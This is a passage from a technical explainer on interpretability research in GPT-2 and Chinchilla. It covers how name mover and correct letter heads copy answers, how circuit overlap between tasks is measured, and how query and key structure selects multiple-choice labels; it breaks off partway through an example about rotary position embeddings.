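The third name doesn't appear in this formula. For a given pair of names in a given order, repeating one of them can't shift the head's attention from that name's first mention to the other's. It can only change how much attention goes to the third name instead of to those two mentions. The paper describes the second head as attending to the repeated name's second mention and to the name that isn't repeated. That can be true on average over many pairs, but the head's query can't be directing attention away from the repeated name, because the head has no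 information about which name is repeated.

A second model, with two layers and one head per layer, resembles GPT-2 small more closely. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query lowered accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. The second head therefore depends on the first to direct its attention, as a name mover depends on earlier heads, but it also depends on the first for much of what it copies.

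The perfect score doesn't show that the model can handle new inputs, because every training batch contained all 60 inputs and none were left for testing. The paper also didn't test longer or more varied sequences. Still, the one-layer model shows that a model can pick the right name without a name mover head.

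## Testing whether the same heads serve another task

A head that copies names might be specialized for names, or it might copy other tokens in other tasks. Merullo and colleagues tested this by comparing the indirect object task with one about colored objects. They found a 78% overlap in the attention heads used for the two tasks.

### The Colored Objects task

Each prompt lists three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the color of one of them. A solved example with other objects comes first, which makes a color the likely next word. The 1,000 prompts use 17 kinds of object and eight colors.

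The sentences have little in common with those about Mary and John, but both tasks require the model to find a repeated word and copy one of several candidate tokens. In the indirect object task, the model must avoid copying the repeated name, whereas here it must use the repeated word, "pencil", to find the answer.

GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so Merullo and colleagues switched to GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. Its answer was always one of the three colors in the question, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

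The indirect object circuit was first found in GPT-2 small, so it had to be found again in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 medium scored the right name higher on all 1,000 test prompts, and path patching backwards from the logits showed the same sequence of steps as in GPT-2 small. The main exception was the negative mover head 19.1, which lowers the score of the repeated name instead of the answer.

### The same movers with a different signal

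Merullo and colleagues then repeated the path patching on Colored Objects:

| Step | Indirect object task | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads | Mostly the same heads, including 6.4 and 9.3 |
| Direct the movers' queries | S-inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13, away from the repeated name | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, toward the object in question |
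| Copy the answer | Mover heads including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 | The same heads, with 15.14 and 16.15 contributing most |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | 19.1 contributes only about 1% |

One appendix gives the third S-inhibition head as 13.14 instead of 13.13.

Heads 15.14 and 16.15 account for 28% and 13% of the logit difference on Colored Objects. As with names, the evidence that they copy colors is that the more they attend to a color, the more they write in its direction. The relative importance of the heads differs between the two tasks, and head 18.5, for example, matters much more for names.

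The main difference is how the movers select their target. Content gatherer heads bring information about which option the prompt asks for to the final position, where the movers' queries use it. In Colored Objects, content gatherers attend from the final position mostly to the second "pencil" and to the word "color". Merullo and colleagues took the term "content gatherer" from an earlier study of how DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions.

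To test this role, the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing, while doing the same to three random heads from those layers left it at 49.9%. Blocking only the attention to "pencil" also brought accuracy down to about chance, but blocking only the attention to "color" did not lower it. The heads therefore seem to carry information about which object the question refers to. The model can use other parts of the prompt to determine that the answer should be a color.

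The S-inhibition heads are active on this task, but they spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the solved example, so they don't single out the wrong options. Replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Head 19.1 puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and usually less than 5% on the colors.

### What the 78% counts

The 78% is the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in either, a measure called intersection over union (IoU) or Jaccard similarity:

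$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|C_1\cap C_2|}{|C_1\cup C_2|} = \frac{25}{25+4+3} = \frac{25}{32}$$

The four heads found only in the indirect object circuit are the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1. The three found only in the Colored Objects circuit are the content gatherers. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads from this model would have about two heads in common, for an IoU of 4%, so chance can't explain the overlap between the two circuits.

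The exact overlap depends on the cutoff for including heads in a circuit. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching because this was the strictest cutoff that included the heads they had identified for both tasks. They don't report the overlap at other cutoffs. If a looser cutoff added the same six heads to both circuits, the overlap would rise to 31/38, or 82%. If it added six different heads to each circuit, the overlap would fall to 25/44, or 57%.

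Later work found that the measured overlap between tasks depends on the selection cutoff. *K-MSHC* (2025) compared heads for different tasks in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at several cutoffs, and the overlap between grammar and arithmetic fell more steeply than that of other pairs as the selection became stricter. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that the overlap between symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems peaked and then declined as more neurons were selected, which suggests that the three formats share a small core of neurons and that the others are specific to each format. Plotting overlap against the cutoff for the two GPT-2 medium circuits would be more informative than the single figure of 78%.

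IoU also weights every head equally, so a head that supplies 28% of the logit difference counts the same as one that barely passes the cutoff. The seven heads that differ include all those that Merullo and colleagues identified as directing the movers' queries, so the circuits differ most at the step that determines the answer.

### Forcing the S-inhibition heads to help

Since the model always chose one of the three colors, a signal to avoid the two wrong ones should help. Merullo and colleagues forced the S-inhibition heads and 19.1 to split their attention at the final position evenly between the two wrong colors:

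| Heads whose attention the researchers set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new errors. The movers also responded as expected from the indirect object circuit. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, their attention to the wrong colors fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Attention to the right color held steady or rose, by 2.7 points on average. Among the heads that the researchers hadn't changed, those with the largest original effect on the logits tended to gain most (rank correlation 0.69).

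This is good evidence that the connection from S-inhibition heads to mover heads isn't limited to names. The S-inhibition heads can steer the mover heads away from colors too, even in a prompt with a different structure.

The 93.7% measures how reliably the rest of the model responds to the signal. It doesn't show that GPT-2 medium can nearly solve the task, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide which two of the three colors were wrong, and ruling those out leaves only the right answer. A test that doesn't depend on the right answer would direct the heads to two colors chosen at random and check whether the model outputs the third.

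The combined figure also mixes two mechanisms. Head 19.1 lowers the wrong colors' scores directly, so its 78.1% is weak evidence about the movers. The 81.5% is more relevant, although head 12.3 also lowers the scores of the colors it attends to. Merullo and colleagues judged that effect too small to explain the gain. Forcing other heads from the same layers to attend to the wrong colors would be a useful control.

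The intervention also doesn't show that the model normally uses this connection on Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the content gatherers write their output too late for the S-inhibition heads to use it. The position of the heads is consistent with this, since head 12.3 can't read what head 12.15 writes in the same layer.

Some evidence suggests that S-inhibition heads have a wider role. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, these heads in GPT-2 small are active mainly in lists and other places where the text should avoid repetition. At a comma, for example, they attend to earlier items in the list.

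### Tasks that need something other than copying

High overlap is only informative if some other pair of tasks has low overlap. The usual contrast is the greater-than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied in GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). The model is given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to continue with two digits above 32. Copying doesn't help, because the right answers aren't in the prompt. Attention heads bring the start year to the final position, but most of the effect on the logits comes from MLPs 8 to 11, according to the paper's poster. Merullo and colleagues report essentially no overlap between the greater-than circuit and the indirect object circuit in the same model, either in which heads they use or in what those heads do.

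They also traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 medium, along with prompts such as "The capital of France is". Their overlap figures for these tasks are shares of the new task's circuit, including its MLPs, so they aren't comparable with the 78%. Counting only attention heads and using IoU throughout puts them on the same scale:

| Compared with Colored Objects | Heads in the circuit | Heads in common | IoU |
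|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object task | 29 | 25 | 78% |
| Greater-than | 9 | 4 | 12% |
| Capitals | 7 | 4 | 13% |

The contrast is large, but differences in circuit size exaggerate it. A circuit of nine heads can't have an IoU above 32% with one of 28, even if the larger circuit contains all nine. The paper is also inconsistent about mover head 14.14, which it counts as common to greater-than and Colored Objects but not to the indirect object task, although an appendix lists it among that task's movers.

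The capitals task also shows that a head shared between tasks doesn't necessarily perform the same function in each. Four of the task's seven final heads are mover heads on the other two tasks, but here they attend to "France" and promote "Paris", so they aren't copying the token they attend to. Either earlier MLPs have stored the capital at the "France" position, or the heads' weights convert the country into its capital. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes more generally that a head used in several tasks may produce different outputs in each.

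### Running one task's circuit on another

If two tasks really use the same mechanism, the circuit for one should be able to do the other. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested this directly in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on task A while replacing everything outside task B's circuit with values from a corrupted prompt, one that calls for a different answer. The share of performance that survives is the cross-task faithfulness:

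$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here *m* is the task's score, such as the logit difference. If the model scores 3.0 on normal prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, and another task's circuit scores 0.6, the cross-task faithfulness is 0.2.

Across all pairs of tasks, overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness, at 0.86 when the researchers counted components and 0.83 when they counted the connections between them. But a moderate overlap didn't reliably predict faithfulness for a single pair. The circuit for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58 with the one for naming a word's category, as in "diamonds, and other gems". The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. IoU doesn't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. The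 category circuit was also much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) applied both measures to the indirect object task, Colored Objects and other tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The indirect object task, Colored Objects and a task about tracking which object is in which box formed a group with an average connection IoU of 0.27, compared with a median of 0.11 for all pairs. This extends Merullo and colleagues' result to newer models, but the overlap figure is much lower than theirs. The two overlap figures measure different things, since two circuits can contain the same heads and connect them differently.

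The group was much less clear in cross-task faithfulness. The circuits in GPT-2 medium suggest a possible reason. The indirect object circuit lacks the content gatherers, and blocking those heads' attention to the question reduces performance on Colored Objects to chance. The indirect object circuit would therefore probably do badly on Colored Objects, even though it contains 25 of the 28 heads in that task's circuit. Neither study tested this in GPT-2 medium.

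### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Some components appear in nearly every circuit. In the 2024 study of GPT-2 small, the circuits for even unrelated tasks had a component IoU of about 0.25, although their connections overlapped by only about 0.05 to 0.15. In the five larger models, every MLP belonged to every task's circuit. Excluding the connections common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

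Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, take this as a reason to doubt that shared components imply a shared algorithm, and cite Merullo and colleagues' 78% as an example. They found circuits for six tasks in five models, then removed each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should reduce accuracy on that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

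| Parts of the model in the circuit | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs, found with EAP-IG | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLPs, found with RelP | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons, found with EAP-IG | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons, found with RelP | 26.8 |

EAP-IG and RelP are fast approximations to activation patching. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Overlap figures are therefore comparable only when the same method found all the circuits.

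The results give strong reason for caution about whole circuits, but less about mover heads. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, so removing these circuits hardly tested attention heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, the 17 components common to all six tasks included only three heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, and their two contrasting tasks had much less overlap. That partly answers the criticism, but they didn't test whether removing the common heads does more damage to these two tasks than to others.

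Similar wording in two prompts could also make their circuits overlap. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled for this by varying the wording and the operation separately. They found that the circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" stayed similar when they wrote the numbers as words, but changed when they asked the model to spell out the expression instead of calculating it. The Colored Objects comparison varies the wording, because its prompts use different words from the indirect object prompts. It would also need a control that keeps the list of objects but asks for something that doesn't require copying, such as how many there are.

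### The same function in different heads

Low overlap between the top-ranked heads for two tasks doesn't prove that the tasks use different mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues ranked heads by direct effect in the two larger GPT-2 models and compared the top ten for each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 xl. Yet four of the top ten indirect object heads in GPT-2 xl acted as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative mover on both. When more heads can copy, different ones can rank highest for each task.

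*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found a similar pattern in heads that make models reuse words from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation returned different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly included a common component that also worked on the other relations.

An experimenter can check whether heads serve several tasks by choosing them on some tasks and testing them on another. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) did this with four types of cue that can sway a model's answer. It ranked heads on three types, patched the top eight together on the fourth, and repeated this with each type left out in turn. The top two heads in a Llama model and the top three in a Gemma model were the same every time. For mover heads, an experimenter could rank heads on tasks about names and colors, then patch the top ones on a task about objects.

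*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) sets criteria for calling a head common to two tasks. The head must rank near the top on both, using prompts with different content, and patching must confirm its effect. The cutoff for ranking is the square root of the number of heads, which would be 20 in GPT-2 medium, so the experimenter can't adjust it after seeing the circuits. The head must also write in similar directions on both tasks, but this criterion doesn't suit mover heads, which should write toward "Mary" on one task and "blue" on the other. A copying test on each task would be the natural replacement.

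Reuse should also help explain which prompts a model gets right. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models almost always failed an arithmetic problem written in words if they made little use of the circuit they used for digits. Stronger use made a right answer more likely but didn't guarantee one. GPT-2 medium fails on about half of the Colored Objects prompts, so it would suit a similar test. If its mover heads copy strongly on both the prompts it gets right and those it gets wrong, and differ only in which color they attend to, the errors come from choosing which color to copy, not from the copying itself.

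## Heads that copy the answer letter in Chinchilla 70B

A multiple-choice question also separates choosing an answer from copying it, because the model has to output a letter instead of the answer itself. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how this works in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads (5,120 in all, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small). They found heads, which they called correct letter heads, that attend from the final position to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. These are mover heads that copy A, B, C or D.

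### Knowing the answer and finding its letter

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to accounting. Each prompt lists four options labeled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (". Without the open parenthesis, the model spreads its probability over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter.

Researchers can score a model by whether it prefers the right letter or by whether it prefers the text of the right option. With five solved examples in the prompt, three models of the Chinchilla family got these scores:

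| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model clearly beats that only when scored by answer text, which suggests that it can identify some correct answers but can't match them to their letters. This is weak evidence on its own, since 32% is only seven points above chance.

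A synthetic task provides better evidence because it requires no factual knowledge. The model sees a word fragment such as "concent" and has to give the letter of the matching option out of four. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance. The smaller models had the same loss as a model that spreads its probability evenly over the four letters, so they predicted that the answer would be one of the letters but not which one. Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller models probably failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard.

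Newer and smaller models also seem to choose an option before they find its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, the position of the winning option can be read from the activations just after the last option, but its letter can be read only closer to the answer.

### Ranking components when there are four possible answers

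For the circuit analysis, Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does especially well, and left out the solved examples. A question with four options has no single wrong answer to subtract, so they replaced the logit difference with a net effect:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, h\cdot\Big(u_x - \frac{u_A+u_B+u_C+u_D}{4}\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the output of a head or MLP at the final position, $u_x$ is the unembedding vector of the correct letter, and $\sigma$ is the scale from the final normalization. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of B and 1 to the logits of A, C and D. The average is 1.5, so the head's net effect is +1.5 if B is correct and −0.5 otherwise.

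A component that raises the logits of all four letters equally scores zero, so the ranking misses components that make the model answer with a letter at all. Lieberum and colleagues found several of these while exploring. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would include them, but would mix this effect with that of choosing between the letters.

Averaged over 128 prompts, 80% of the positive direct effect came from 45 components: 32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs. The 80% leaves out components with a negative effect, so it isn't a share of the final logit. If the positive effects added up to 20 logits and the negative ones to −8, the 45 components would supply 16 logits, but the net total would be 12.

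To check the list, the researchers ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a second question. They then scored the model against the second question's answer. The patch recovered most of the loss and accuracy that the model gets when it runs on the second question normally, so the 45 components together carry most of the information about which letter to output.

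They are only part of the circuit, though. The inserted outputs already reflect what earlier components did on the other question, so a test like this can succeed without identifying any of those components. Lieberum and colleagues describe the components found this way as a cross-section of the circuit.

Patching one component at a time gave messier results. Total effects were only loosely related to direct effects, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later components responded to the patch, as in self-repair. Nearly all of the 45 components had a negative total effect on prompts where B was the right answer. The researchers couldn't explain this and decided not to use total effects to shorten the list. The evidence for any single component therefore comes mainly from its direct effect and what it attends to.

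### Four kinds of head

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads by where they attend from the final position. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because a head that attends to a very short value vector moves little information. Most heads fell into four groups:

| Kind of head | Where it attends from the final position |
|---|---|
| Correct letter | The label of the right option |
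| Uniform | All four labels about equally |
| Single letter | Mostly one fixed label, such as B |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The boundaries between the groups aren't sharp, and a few heads fit none of them. The amplification heads are late in the network, and the researchers guess that these heads strengthen information already at the end of the prompt. The head with the largest direct effect, L40 H62 (layer 40, head 62), is a correct letter head. The forum post *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* later reported similar groups of heads in Llama 3 models.

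Uniform and single letter heads rank surprisingly high. A head that always adds 4 logits to B has a net effect of +3 when B is right and −1 when B is wrong. This averages to zero if each letter is right equally often, and to +0.2 if B is right on 30% of the prompts. A head with a high average must therefore change its output at least a little with the answer, or its average must be inflated by an uneven sample.

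Lieberum and colleagues report that most single-letter heads don't seem to behave differently depending on the answer. They suggest that these heads may still pick out the answer together, even though none can alone. Most of the 13 MLPs were also specialized. They contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were right, and otherwise did little or even worked against the right answer. An average over all prompts hides this, so a report on answer-letter heads should give the net effect separately for each right letter, as the researchers do in an appendix.

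### How the right answer reaches the query

Each label comes before the text of its option. Since information only moves forward, the token "B" can't encode whether the text after it is right. A label can at most reflect the options before it, so D, for example, could encode that A, B and C were all wrong. A correct letter head therefore has to get most of its information about the answer through its query.

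To find the source, the researchers path-patched the output of earlier components at the final position into each correct letter head, and measured how much the head then attended to the right letter. Six heads had the strongest effects:

- L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20 attend to the last tokens of the right option's text. The researchers named them content gatherers.
- L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56 attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt. They may clean up or strengthen what the content gatherers have written.

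L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent effect. It had already stood out in the single-component patching, with a small direct effect but a very large total effect. The difference comes from its influence on the correct letter heads.

One of the example prompts asks when Marx thought religion would disappear, and option C says that this would follow a socialist revolution. On such a prompt the route would be:

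1. L24 H18 attends from the final position to the end of option C's text and writes information about that option.
2. This changes the query of L40 H62, which attends to the label C.
3. The OV circuit of L40 H62 raises the logit of C.

The content gatherers sometimes split their attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. An experimenter can use the heads' attention to sort the model's mistakes by cause. If L24 H18 attends to the wrong option and L40 H62 attends to that option's label, the model chose the wrong answer but labeled it correctly. If L24 H18 attends to the right option but the model outputs the wrong letter, the labeling is the more likely cause.

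Lieberum and colleagues also tested the copying separately from the attention. They took the residual stream at each label, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and calculated the net effect the head would have if it attended only to that label. This measure is similar to the copy score that Wang and colleagues used for name movers, but it keeps the size of the effect.

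The effect grew steadily from layer to layer. Nearly all of the growth came from MLPs at the label positions, mostly after layer 15, whichever option was correct. The correct letter heads also differed in which MLPs they depended on. The residual stream after the first MLP was enough to show that the name movers in GPT-2 small copy, but a test that early in Chinchilla could underestimate how strongly a head copies a letter.

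How the content gatherers find the right option is less clear. The researchers speculate that the query at the final position holds a compressed version of the question and matches the option most similar to it. Later studies examined similar heads that attend to an option's text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku such heads respond to a "correct answer" feature in the keys. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that a single direction in the keys strongly influences which option the heads attend to, and that persuasive text can shift it.

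### Reducing the queries and keys to three dimensions

Knowing that L24 H18 changes the query of L40 H62 doesn't tell us what the query asks for. It could be "the label B", "the second label" or something else. To find out, Lieberum and colleagues first looked for the part of the queries and keys that distinguishes the four labels. From 1,024 prompts, they collected each correct letter head's query at the final position and its keys at the labels. They split each vector into its average over the dataset and a remainder, or delta, that depends on the prompt and the label:

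$$q = q_\mu + q_\delta, \qquad k = k_\mu + k_\delta$$

The attention score is then a sum of three terms:

$$q\cdot k = q_\delta\cdot k_\delta + q_\mu\cdot k_\delta + q\cdot k_\mu$$

The last term is the same for all four labels, so it can't favor one over another. The term $q_\mu\cdot k_\delta$ could favor the right label if that label's key carried a mark of correctness that matched the average query. But when the researchers measured the terms, only $q_\delta\cdot k_\delta$ identified the right letter. This fits the order of the tokens, since each label comes before its option and so can't carry a mark of whether that option is correct. The researchers suggest that the average query instead helps distinguish labels from other tokens.

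Next they applied singular value decomposition to the deltas of the queries and keys together. Three directions captured about 65 to 80% of the variance in every correct letter head. To test whether the other directions mattered, they took the queries and keys from one prompt, reduced them to three dimensions, computed the attention, and patched it into a run on another prompt. The loss was the same as with the full vectors. So three dimensions are enough for the choice between A, B, C and D, although the head's value vectors have 128.

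In L40 H62, the keys form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each letter. The queries point toward the cluster of the correct letter but are more spread out. The researchers speculate that the keys stay the same whichever answer is correct, and that the spread in the queries reflects the model's uncertainty. But in every correct letter head, the query and key clusters overlap considerably for at least two letters, so a single head may confuse some of the options.

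The tetrahedron is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any head that tells the four labels apart about equally well would produce one, whether it does so by their order or by the letters themselves. Every prompt supplies one key for each label, so the centers of the four clusters add up to zero once the average is subtracted, and four vectors that add up to zero span at most three dimensions. Sun and colleagues make a related point, that keys at the labels can show strong structure simply because the labels are different tokens. The patching result is more informative, because it shows that the head can choose the right label without the other dimensions.

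### Testing for "Nth item in a list"

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". On this view, the key at B marks the second item, and the query asks for the second item when that option is right. In a normal prompt the second item always has the label B, so a head that looked for the letter B would behave in the same way. The researchers therefore changed the prompts and repeated the patching:

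| Change to the prompt | Result with three-dimensional queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons in place of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| Digits 1 to 4 as labels | The heads seem to contribute nothing, and the model does poorly even without patching |

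The punctuation and the introduction clearly don't matter. A label's exact position doesn't seem to matter either, because the two prompts in each test had different lengths and their labels were at different positions.

The partial recovery with random letters suggests that the heads use both the order of the labels and the letters A to D themselves. If they used only order, new letters should make no difference, and if they used only the letters, there should be very little recovery. The researchers also mention that the heads may track order but do it better for familiar labels, since Chinchilla probably saw many more lists labelled A, B, C, D than X, P, B, G.

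The geometry shows where the loss comes from. With random letters, the deltas for L40 H62 point in roughly the same directions as before, but they are shorter. The score is a product of the query and the key, so shortening both has a large effect. In a regular tetrahedron, a query that points exactly at one corner gives each of the other three a score of minus one third as much. Suppose the right label normally scores 3 and the others −1, and that all of the head's attention goes to the labels:

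| Length of the query and key deltas | Score of the right label | Score of each other label | Attention to the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | −1 | 95% |
| Half | 0.75 | −0.25 | 48% |
| A quarter | 0.19 | −0.06 | 30% |

When the deltas are a quarter of their normal length, the head still favors the right label but is barely better than chance. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a high similarity between the new and old deltas is poor evidence that the head still works, and their lengths have to be reported too.

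The digits are a weaker test because more than the labels changed. The tokenizer would have merged "(1)" into a single token, so the researchers rewrote the labels and the end of the prompt. They report informally that the values at the digits looked intact, but the heads barely attended to the digits. The OV circuit could perhaps still copy a digit, but the QK circuit doesn't select one. Short deltas can't be the whole explanation, since they would only spread attention evenly over the four labels. It seems more likely that the part of the query that picks out labels in general doesn't respond to digits.

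A more direct test would keep the letters A to D but shuffle them so that order and letter identify different options, for example by labelling the second option D. Nanda's forum post *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which shares the paper's title, describes shuffling as a way to track the feature for "line labelled B". When Wong and colleagues permuted the labels in newer models, the internal representation of position changed a lot in Qwen3 8B and much less in Llama 3.2 3B, so the mixture may differ between models.

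In a reply under Nanda's post, a member of the team gives a reason to expect such a mixture. If the second choice is always labelled B in training, nothing pushes the model to separate "look for B" from "look for the second choice". Both work, and using both may work better than using one.

### What the pseudocode leaves out

Lieberum and colleagues summarized a correct letter head as a short program:

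1. Get an item number for each token from the keys.
2. Get the number of the right item from the query at the final position.
3. Find the token whose item number matches best.
4. Get the identity of that token from the values.
5. Raise that token's logit.

This is just the ordinary attention calculation with names attached to the queries, keys and values, and the researchers say the names are only roughly right. "Item number" is too general a name, because the signal gets weaker when the labels are random letters and weaker still when they are digits.

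The program also picks the best match even when its score is only slightly higher than the others, whereas a real head divides its attention according to the scores. In the table above, the program would return the right label in all three rows, while the head's attention would go from almost entirely on the right label to spread almost evenly across the labels. For the same reason, the program doesn't predict the head's behavior well on unusual lists. If the labels were 1, 2, C, D, the program would treat the four items alike, but the head probably wouldn't.

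The researchers conclude that code like this is a reasonable way to describe how a whole circuit works, but that more detailed predictions need the vectors themselves. That seems right, and it applies to verbal descriptions too. "Attends to the label of the right option" is accurate for normal MMLU prompts but would mislead someone who wanted to use the head on a list with digits.

Nanda guesses that this kind of messiness occurs at all model sizes, so researchers may as well study it in small models, where experiments are much faster. The analysis of Chinchilla took many months of manual work, though the methods carried over from GPT-2 small without much trouble.

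### Pointing to the right item or away from the wrong one

Name movers and correct letter heads both copy what they attend to, and earlier heads direct that attention through the query. In GPT-2 small, the earlier S-inhibition heads attend to the wrong answer, whereas in Chinchilla the content gatherers attend to the text of the right option and direct the correct letter heads to its label.

With only two candidates, an experimenter can't tell from the mover head's attention which kind of steering is happening. Raising the attention score of "Mary" by 2 multiplies the ratio of attention on "Mary" to attention on "John" by about 7.4, and so does lowering the score of "John" by 2. The experimenter has to look at what the earlier heads attend to.

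With four options, the two methods are no longer equivalent. A signal against one wrong option still leaves three, so a head that received only that signal would be right about a third of the time. To find the answer by avoidance, the model would need a signal against each of the three wrong options, like those Merullo and colleagues supplied by hand against the wrong colors. One signal toward the right option is enough for a list of any length.

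In both models, the signal seems to combine a position with a token. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs. The Chinchilla experiments changed the labels throughout the prompt, which alters the keys and the queries at once, so they can't show how much of the combined signal comes from the content gatherers. Patching in only the output of L24 H18 from a prompt with shuffled labels would show this. L24 H18 would be passing on an item number if the correct letter heads then attended to the label in the same position, and the letter itself if they attended to the same letter in its new position.

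## Answer-letter heads in later models and their use in scoring

DeepMind never released Chinchilla 70B, so later studies of answer letters use smaller open models. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) focused on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 0724 7B. They took questions from MMLU and from HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a short text. They also built a task called Colors, whose prompts state that corn is yellow, ask what color corn is and list four colors. Every model could name the color when no options were given, so a wrong letter on Colors is a failure to handle the multiple-choice format.

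### From choosing an option to writing its letter

To find where the model chooses its answer, Wiegreffe and colleagues moved the right answer to a different option and patched the residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, the answer switched when they patched layer 24. A single attention head in that layer caused the switch.

They also projected each head's output onto the vocabulary, which is close to direct logit attribution. In each layer, only one to four heads noticeably promoted any answer letter. Some of these mattered only for particular letters, like the single letter heads in Chinchilla. The MLPs raised all four letters about equally, and the attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 accounted for most of the difference between the right letter and the others.

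The two methods point to different layers, which suggests that the head in layer 24 doesn't write the letter itself. It may act as a content gatherer head, with later heads turning its signal into a letter. The projection shows only what those later heads write, so calling them mover heads would also require showing that they attend to the label.

Results with unusual labels suggest that copying isn't the whole mechanism. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't labels in the prompt. They switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. A head that only copies labels can't produce an A that isn't one of them, so some component must be turning "first option" into the letter that usually goes with it. With the labels 1 to 4, the models gave A to D almost no probability at any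 layer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched between prompts that had the right answer in the same position but labeled the options differently, one with letters and the other with digits. In this test, layer 29 mattered most in Olmo. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 the token found there.

### The QK-score

If a head attends to the right option, an experimenter could read the answer from the head instead of from the model's output. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) turned this into a scoring method in *Listening to the Wise Few*. They look for what they call select-and-copy heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the newline after the right option. Unlike a label, the newline comes after the option's text, so it can carry information about whether the option is right.

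The QK-score of option *i* is the dot product of a head's query at the last token and its key at that newline:

$$S(i) = q_N\cdot k_{t_i}$$

Here *N* is the last position and $t_i$ is the position of the newline after option *i*. The predicted answer is the option with the highest score.

The score leaves out rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most recent models apply to queries and keys. RoPE rotates pairs of entries in each vector by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a head's real attention depends partly on distance. For example, take a head with two dimensions and the query (2, 1), and suppose that RoPE turns the keys clockwise relative to the query by 120°, 90°, 60° and 30° for options A to D:

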